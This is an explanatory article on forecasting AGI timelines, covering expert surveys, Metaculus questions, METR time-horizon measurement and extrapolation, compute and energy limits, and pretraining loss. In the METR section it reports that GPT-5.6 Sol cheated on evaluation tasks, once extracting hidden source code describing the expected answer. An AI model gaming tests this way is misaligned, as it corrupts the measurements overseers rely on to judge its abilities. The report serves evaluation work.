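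The blogger titotal pointed out the mistake and analysed it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The share of people expected to judge that an outcome has happened can differ greatly from the probability of that outcome. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of colleagues to judge it rapid, should answer 23%. Someone else may give rapid progress a 23% chance and expect almost nobody to report it if it doesn't happen. That person might answer 2%, the share in the most likely case. Titotal also argued that many panellists had probably misunderstood the question, which was long and complicated.

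The institute corrected the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The new wording is that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that progress matches the rapid scenario. The institute maintained that the main findings were unaffected. The AGI question in the eighth wave avoids this problem because it asks for the probability of a definite event, though a reader could easily miss that the event is a majority of panellists agreeing.

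### Fixed tests on Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability distribution and revise it later. The site combines the entries into a community forecast that gives more weight to recent ones. Question writers try to avoid arguments about what counts as AGI by setting out tests in advance, and the forecast date depends heavily on which tests they choose.

In January 2020, the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) posted a question about the first "weakly general" AI system. To qualify, a single system must do several things that a typical college graduate finds easy. According to The Decoder, these include solving the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from a picture and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must also be able to explain how it works.

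Barnett (2020) published the fuller version, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August 2020. It has four conditions. One is a two-hour conversation in which human judges ask difficult questions to find out whether they are talking to a machine. According to a copy of the rules, participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The system must also answer expert questions across many subjects, solve job-interview programming problems, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. As of late 2026, the robot task is the obvious obstacle, and the written questions and programming are easier.

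In mid-2026, the Metaculus forecasters' median for the weak version was 3 September 2027, and the middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to November 2029. For the full version, the median was 8 November 2030, and the middle half ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

The full forecast has moved much closer since 2020, and nearly all of that change happened before 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the median was once 50 years away. An archived copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) shows that it was April 2030 by February 2025. The median moved out to 2033 during the disappointments of 2025 and was still there in February 2026. By the middle of 2026 it had returned to late 2030, a few months later than in February 2025.

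The weak forecast has moved differently. The Decoder reported that its median fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 passed without a qualifying system. In October 2025 the median was 15 August 2027, and by mid-2026, after a period of very fast progress, it had moved less than three weeks later. One possible reason is that someone has to put a single system through all the specified tests and announce the result, and AI companies have little commercial reason to test their best models on an old Atari game under someone else's rules. If so, the forecast date reflects the chance that anyone will run the tests as much as it reflects what AI can do.

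In a related Metaculus forecast, the median wait between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Added to the September 2027 median for weak AGI, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for full AGI. Medians of separate forecasts can't strictly be added, and only 357 people answered this question, compared with about 1,900 for full AGI. The order could make sense if superintelligence arrives as software before robots can assemble model cars. More likely, many forecasters answered each question without checking whether the dates fit together.

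The main results cover very different milestones:

| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Earlier date | Even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI | 10% by 2027 | 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | All occupations automatable | 10% by 2037 | 2116 |
| The same researchers, reanalysed in 2024 | Tasks and occupations combined | 20% by 2048 | 2073 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree AGI exists | About 20% by 2039 | About 2057 |
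| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | Weak AGI tests | 25% by September 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus users, mid-2026 | Full AGI tests | 25% by March 2028 | November 2030 |

### Who answers, and how long they think

People who agree to answer questions about the future of AI may not be typical of their field. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, which would make their forecasts too early. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents and describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Still, 85% of the people it contacted did not take part, and most of their views on timelines are unknown.

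Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents. AI Impacts concludes that a representative sample would have given somewhat earlier dates, though the correction would be small because response rates differed little. Question wording is a much bigger problem than any selection effect AI Impacts has been able to find, because one change of wording doubles the forecast wait.

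Metaculus has no list of invited participants to compare its forecasters with. Forecasters choose their own questions, and people who follow AI closely are presumably more likely to choose one about AGI. These forecasters could give earlier dates than a broader group would, but they could also be better informed. The forecasts alone don't show which effect is larger.

The time people spend on each answer also matters. Respondents who spend fifteen minutes on a survey that also covers dozens of other tasks, jobs and risks have perhaps a minute or two for HLMI, while the AI Futures Project spends months on its models. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents are experts in AI with no unusual skill at forecasting, and that answers so far apart cannot mostly be right. An average can be more accurate than the individual answers if their errors cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove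 an error that everyone shares, such as the one introduced by the form of a question.

Superforecasters, who are chosen for their accuracy, give a median year for AGI that is only three years earlier than the experts'. They earned their reputation on questions that were settled within a few years at most, so it is weak evidence that they can forecast the 2040s. Accuracy about the near future also doesn't settle who is right about AGI. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later predicted 2025 progress about equally well.

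As of December 2026, the most serious weakness of these forecasts is their age. The eighth wave of LEAP closed on 11 May, and the ninth, in May and June, dealt with risks. The Metaculus medians date from around the middle of the year. All of these forecasts came before the autumn's results in mathematics and the METR report that prompted the November revisions.

It is hard to guess how much the panel's answers would change if the institute repeated the question now. Its members' views changed little between summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a ten-level scale of AI's likely impact by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. But AI progress was already catching up with some of their shorter-term forecasts. The median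 expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos.

Expert opinion can also change little for years and then shift quickly. Between AI Impacts' surveys of 2016 and 2022, the median forecast for HLMI moved only from 2061 to 2060. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it moved thirteen years earlier, to 2047.

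## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

The AI Futures Project and many other forecasters start from a measurement instead of asking people for dates. METR, whose report prompted the November revisions, measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person, and calls the result a time horizon. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so a forecaster can extend the trend to estimate when AI will complete tasks that take a person a month or a year. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticizes popular readings of METR's chart, quotes the AI Futures Project calling it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

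### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that it updates with new results, describes the current procedure, which has five steps:

1. Collect tasks. The version in use for most of 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to jobs of about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.
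2. Time skilled people. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours average to two.
3. Run the AI agents. Each agent gets six attempts at every task, with tools and a limit on time and text. Staff then check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. Fit a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.
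5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%. These are the two horizons.

The curve in the fourth step is logistic. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here α is higher for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. At a 50% success rate the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 1.39/β doublings below the 50% horizon.

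*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's first time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These are 2.45 doublings apart, so the curve's slope, β, is about 0.57, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43%. The same curve would give GPT-5 a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

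A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. Running the agent again after a failure therefore helps less than a 50% success rate suggests.

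### The trend and its revisions

The original paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time stayed at 196 days when measured from 2019, but it fell from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023, and from 109 to 89 when measured from 2024. The old and new trends are based on mostly the same models, though METR re-estimated only 14 of the original 33. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend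 line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

Over a year, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 3.6, and one of 89 days multiplies it by 17. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the revision, estimates growth of about ten times a year. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models learn from scored attempts, takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Companies could then no longer scale it up faster than their total budgets.

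The table lists selected 50% horizons. The first five come from the January revision, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra now works at METR.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
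| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was 3 hours 6 minutes. When METR added the model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The model was the last point on the chart before METR changed the tasks again.

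When METR (2026) began to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. Their update adds much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended.

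### Turning hours into dates

To extrapolate, a forecaster needs a current horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time. The number of doublings needed is log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon), and multiplying it by the doubling time gives the time until AI reaches the target.

The 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in March 2026. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, so a work-month is 167 hours, which is log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) = 5.75 doublings away. The horizon would reach a work-month in 23 months (early 2028) if it doubles every four months, or in 40 months (mid-2029) if it doubles every seven. A work-year is 9.3 doublings away, so the horizon would reach it in spring 2029 at the faster pace and August 2031 at the slower one.

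The next table adds the 89-day doubling time and the 50% threshold. The dates in the 50% rows are the latest possible for each doubling time, because the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours.

| Target | Doublings from March 2026 | 89 days each | 4 months each | 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month at 50% | 3.4 | January 2027 | April 2027 | March 2028 |
| Work-month at 80% | 5.75 | August 2027 | February 2028 | July 2029 |
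| Work-year at 50% | 7.0 | November 2027 | July 2028 | April 2030 |
| Work-year at 80% | 9.3 | June 2028 | April 2029 | August 2031 |

All twelve dates are extrapolated from one model's results, and they run from January 2027 to August 2031. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date for work-year tasks by nine months if the doubling time is four months, and by sixteen months if it is seven. The doubling time matters more, since the date for work-year tasks at 80% reliability is over three years later with a doubling time of seven months than with one of 89 days. METR has published both of those figures for the same trend, measured over different periods.

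The forecast also depends on the task length chosen as the target. Kokotajlo cut his requirement for an Automated Coder from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, which removed 1.6 doublings. This moves the projected date about six months earlier if task length doubles every four months, or eleven months earlier if it doubles every seven. His April median for that milestone, mid-2028, is close to the date in the fastest column.

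An error in the starting horizon shifts the forecast date once, so it matters less than an error in the doubling time, which adds up over every doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. If the recorded times are off by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month pace. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

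ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong.

### Could the doublings speed up?

An exponential trend has a constant doubling time, while in a superexponential trend each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the last. Starting again from 3.1 hours, the 80% horizon reaches a work-month in September 2027 and a work-year in April 2028, a year earlier than with constant four-month doublings. Infinitely many doublings would take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in July 2029.

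Cotra gives a reason to expect something like an infinite horizon. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to split among several people, because each step depends on what the last one revealed. A day spent writing a simple browser game is a little easier to divide. A month-long project divides well, and a project that takes years of work practically has to be divided. Few tasks therefore need a year of work that can't be split up. If an agent could dependably do 80-hour tasks, some copies might plan and assign the work while others carried it out, and together they could keep making progress on a project of any size. Extending the horizon from two weeks to two years might then be easier than extending it from two hours to two weeks.

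Cotra doubts that splitting a large project into written tickets for AI agents would fully work, because people on such projects benefit from an understanding of the whole that no set of tickets contains. Splitting a six-month project so cleanly that workers don't need that understanding might itself be a two-month task. Still, agents can cheaply write far more documentation than a human team would put up with, and Cotra thinks the approach might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. In March 2026, Cotra guessed that time horizons on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

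The historical data offer less support for superexponential growth. METR fitted an exponential curve and a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a fixed date, to models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. GPT-5's time horizon of 25 minutes at an 80% success rate also looked low beside the superexponential line in *AI 2027*, which a commenter on tdo's post read as reaching four hours by the end of 2025. METR's data ended before most of the recent fast growth, but that growth doesn't settle the question either. Over two years, a single switch to a shorter, constant doubling time, caused by the expansion of reinforcement learning, would look much the same as a doubling time that keeps shrinking. The two would lead to very different dates for when AI can complete tasks that take a person a year of work.

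Horizons can also grow faster even if AI improves at a steady rate. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult METR's tasks are for AI models and compared this with how long the tasks take humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If Cotra is right that long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, difficulty could level off again somewhere above 30 hours, and steady improvement would carry models through that range very quickly. Difficulty could also rise more steeply there. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the same relationship will hold for longer tasks, so extending a straight line from 3 hours to 2,000 requires guessing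 the difficulty of tasks that METR had not yet built.

### Limits of the measure

The suite had too few tasks that the best models still failed. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, of which Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few failures, it is hard to tell at what task length the success rate falls to 50%, so the confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the four-month pace. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated".

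The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. METR had times from successful human attempts for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the times across the whole suite are expert estimates.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained and have clear instructions, so that people and agents who have never seen the project can attempt them. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

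METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for similar trends in other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach today's software horizon in a little over two years at the four-month pace, and in almost four years at the seven-month pace.

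For some kinds of work, the time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of how hard it is for AI. A model may fail at a task that takes a person seconds but succeed at one that takes all day. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time predicted AI success poorly in video understanding, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

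The November update includes tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are only two kinds of task, but designing good evaluations is close to what AI researchers do, so the result matters for any forecast that extrapolates from coding to automated research.

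Even with a perfect measurement, it would be unclear how long a horizon AI needs for full automation. METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, even though many people work eight-hour days. Cotra wonders whether the concept breaks down once tasks take several weeks, and reports a colleague's suggestion to measure difficulty by how long a large human team would need. A team may finish in a few months a project that would take one person ten years, so this measure would change how the longest tasks rank in difficulty and change the horizon needed for full automation.

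### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks without relying on how long tasks take humans. It uses item-response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who took different exams. This method gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, and adjusts them all together until they best reproduce the results. A simple average wouldn't work because models are tested on different benchmarks, and 80% on an easy one may indicate less ability than 20% on a hard one.

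Suppose one model scores 90% on benchmark A and 30% on benchmark B, and a newer model has taken only B and scores 60%. The first model's results show that B is harder, so the newer model gets a higher ability score even though it never took A. Chains of such overlaps can link models released years apart, even after the newest ones have reached the maximum score on the old tests.

METR's method belongs to the same statistical family as Epoch AI's index, but it ties a task's difficulty to the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian explain that without this tie, Epoch AI can combine many kinds of benchmark, but its index is harder to interpret. Still, when they calculated abstract ability scores from METR's tasks and rescaled them, the results were almost identical to METR's time horizons. METR's chart may therefore be more reliable as a record of growing ability on those tasks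 than as a measurement in hours.

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall index score of 166, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The index also has separate versions for particular subjects. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167, so a forecaster interested in automated coding would rank Fable 5.1 above Astra.

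The index's faster rise since September 2024 is one of the main pieces of evidence that AI progress sped up. That evidence is good only in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have focused their training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in those subjects, but none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models have no external tools. WeirdML V2 has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change.

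Gregory Lewis, in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects to any statement about the speed of progress. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that a point on a capability index, or a doubling of the time horizon, always represents the same amount of improvement. Stretching one part of the scale could turn steady progress into acceleration, or the reverse. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that this can happen in practice. The objection is weaker for forecasts of a specific event, such as a model completing a specific year-long project, because they can be checked without a scale.

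Some forecasters now use the index to extend METR's chart past the point where its tasks ran out. They match index scores to time horizons for older models and apply the same relationship to new ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) reports that this gives the best models of 1 September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Starting from 3.1 hours in March, that would be three doublings in under six months, much faster than even the 89-day trend. Naam thinks such figures are far too high, because they are 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes, which is based on its internal research work. The two estimates measure different things, since the first is for tidy test tasks and the second is for requests from working researchers. Epoch AI's own trial is consistent with Naam's comparison. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) tested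 the two models at the top of the index on tasks from Epoch's daily work, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

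## Compute, money and research effort as limits on the pace

Extending a trend line assumes that whatever drove the trend will keep growing. AI companies have made progress by using more chips, money and researchers every year, and none of these can grow at recent rates for long. This is the main reason many forecasts give AGI a high chance of arriving before about 2030 and a much lower chance of arriving in each year after that. Lifland's August forecast for an Automated Coder, for example, puts the chance at 50% by January 2030 but doesn't reach 90% until four decades later.

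Forecasters usually combine the inputs into effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company uses ten times as many operations, and a new method needs only a third as many to get the same result, effective compute has grown thirtyfold. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters count growth in factors of ten, and thirtyfold growth is about 1.5 of them.

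More computation and better algorithms have together increased the effective computation used in training by close to tenfold a year recently. The estimates for GPT-3 and GPT-4 in *AI 2027* imply that the computation in OpenAI's largest training runs grew about 4.5 times a year between 2020 and 2023. To measure progress in algorithms, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9 times a year. Combined with the growth in computation, that is roughly 8.5 times a year. The test runs used about one two-millionth of GPT-4's computation, so the figure for algorithms is only a rough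 guide to what the companies achieve.

### The first compute-based forecasts

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drafted the best-known forecast of this kind, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. It estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) and when someone could afford that computation.

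Estimates of the computation needed for AGI start from biology. If a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the first 32 years of life, or roughly a billion seconds. Cotra used this as a low anchor and the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹ operations, as a high one. Cotra placed several estimates for training a neural network of roughly the brain's size between these two, then weighted each anchor and added assumptions about chip prices, better algorithms and the most that anyone would spend. The resulting median forecast was about 2050, which Cotra moved to about 2040 in 2022.

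The anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, so the forecast depends heavily on the weight given to each. GPT-4 used about twenty times the low anchor's computation without transforming the world, which is a reason not to take that anchor at face value. Cotra now forecasts mostly from measurements of what AI can do.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds*, takes as an input the amount of computation needed to train AGI. Davidson's best guess was 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms. The model simulates companies investing in chips and research, with AI gradually taking over some of the work. Its main output is the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. Davidson's median estimate was about three years.

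Davidson has since examined a complication for all such models, which is that some algorithms help only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which one design saves about 10% of the computation in a small run and three-quarters of it in a run 100,000 times larger. Patel and Han's small tests would miss most of that gain. This dependence on scale also means that the two parts of effective compute are not independent, because if training runs stop growing, companies lose the benefit of methods that help only at greater scale. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small given how companies are likely to measure progress, but would like them to publish the data needed to check.

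Sarma and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the central estimates for AGI from compute-centric models fall in the 2030s. They think trends in computation and investment have real predictive value, but want independent researchers to challenge the models' assumptions as rigorously as they would those of a climate model.

### A worked example

Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 10 more factors of ten of effective compute than the best systems had at the end of 2026, with every amount equally likely. The chance that AGI has arrived is then the number of factors of ten gained since then, divided by ten. Suppose also that effective compute grows by one factor of ten a year through 2030 and by 0.3 factors of ten a year afterwards. The slower rate is about what better algorithms alone contributed in Patel and Han's tests, so it roughly represents a world where training runs have stopped growing.

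- By the end of 2030: 4 × 1 = 4 factors, so the chance is 40%.
- By the end of 2035: 4 + (5 × 0.3) = 5.5 factors, so the chance is 55%.

Each year through 2030 adds 10 percentage points to the probability that AGI has arrived, and each year after that adds 3. If AGI had not arrived by the start of 2030, it would have a 14% chance of arriving that year (10 of the remaining 70 points). If it had still not arrived by the start of 2031, the chance for that year would be only 5% (3 of the remaining 60).

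This one set of beliefs can produce almost any of the popular dates, depending on which statistic is quoted. The years 2027 to 2030 are tied as the most likely. The median is spring 2034 and the mean is early 2036. The chance that AGI has arrived doesn't reach 90% until 2047.

The numbers are for illustration only, and some of them matter much more than others:

| Change to the example | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2035 | Median |
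|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 55% | Spring 2034 |
| Growth never slows | 40% | 90% | End of 2031 |
| Growth slows to 0.6 factors a year, not 0.3 | 40% | 70% | Autumn 2032 |
| The slowdown starts two years earlier | 26% | 41% | End of 2038 |
| AGI needs 0 to 5 factors | 80% | 100% | Mid-2029 |
| AGI needs 0 to 20 factors | 20% | 28% | End of 2050 |

The median depends most on the range chosen for the requirement, which is also the assumption with the least evidence behind it. The date of the slowdown is easier to investigate, because chips, power stations and company accounts are visible to some extent. The example leaves out any deliberate slowdown, as well as AI that speeds up AI research, which could keep growth high after 2030. It also assumes that enough effective compute would eventually produce AGI, which some researchers dispute.

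### Money, chips and power in late 2026

OpenAI's revenue can't keep tripling for many more years. The company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. If that tripled every year, it would pass $4 trillion by the end of 2030, which is about the size of Japan's economy. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the annualized figure had barely changed in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short to show that a slowdown has begun, but OpenAI's losses exceed its revenue, so it depends on investors who expect growth to continue.

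Computing capacity has grown even faster than OpenAI's revenue. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the total computing power of the world's AI chips had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Much of the new capacity went into ever larger sites. A contributor to the forum discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* expected the recent growth in training computation to last until 2026, when single companies would finish data centres that draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The next tenfold increase in power would need a ten-gigawatt site or several sites working together.

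The International Energy Agency's projections from November 2026 leave room for few such steps. The agency expects the electricity use of all data centres to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (Asianet Newsable, 2026) lists the constraints as slow grid connections and shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more data centre capacity than the grids can now support, and they will not build all of it.

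Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (Enlit World, 2026). As a rough calculation, suppose AI accounted for a fifth of that and will account for three-quarters of the increase the IEA projects by 2030. AI would then use about five times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025. If computing capacity kept growing 3.3 times a year, it would multiply by almost 400 over the same five years. Chips would have to do about 80 times as much work per unit of electricity, far more than chipmakers have managed in any recent five-year period. Either the IEA's projection is much too low or the growth of computing capacity will slow well before 2030.

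Research labour is harder to count than compute or money. Companies can hire more people, but the supply of experienced AI researchers can't triple every year, and new hires also need chips for their experiments.

### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

If better algorithms can replace more computation, these shortages matter less. The strongest evidence for this comes from figures that the companies used to keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure as a basis for safety limits that all the companies could share.

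Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads "I really like" and gives a probability to every possible next fragment. The score for that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average over all N fragments:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

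GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%, for the correct fragment. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761, or 47%, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732, or 48%. Even small gains become harder to achieve as loss falls. In the usual scaling laws, loss approaches a floor as computation increases, and each tenfold increase in computation removes less loss than the one before.

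In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, excluding the one unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten.

According to Pachocki, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) also lists an expectation that more transformative capabilities will appear at losses between about 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

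The date OpenAI might reach that range depends on which part of the record one extrapolates. The table starts from the unreleased model's 0.732 in November 2026. Its middle row uses the average rate between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Rate of fall | Loss of 0.70 | Loss of 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 a year, as since February 2026 | February 2027 | March 2027 |
| 0.041 a year, the average since GPT-4 | September 2027 | Early 2028 |
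| 0.022 a year, as before February 2026 | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |

None of these is a date for AGI, because nobody has shown what loss AGI would require. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level.

### Doubts about the acceleration

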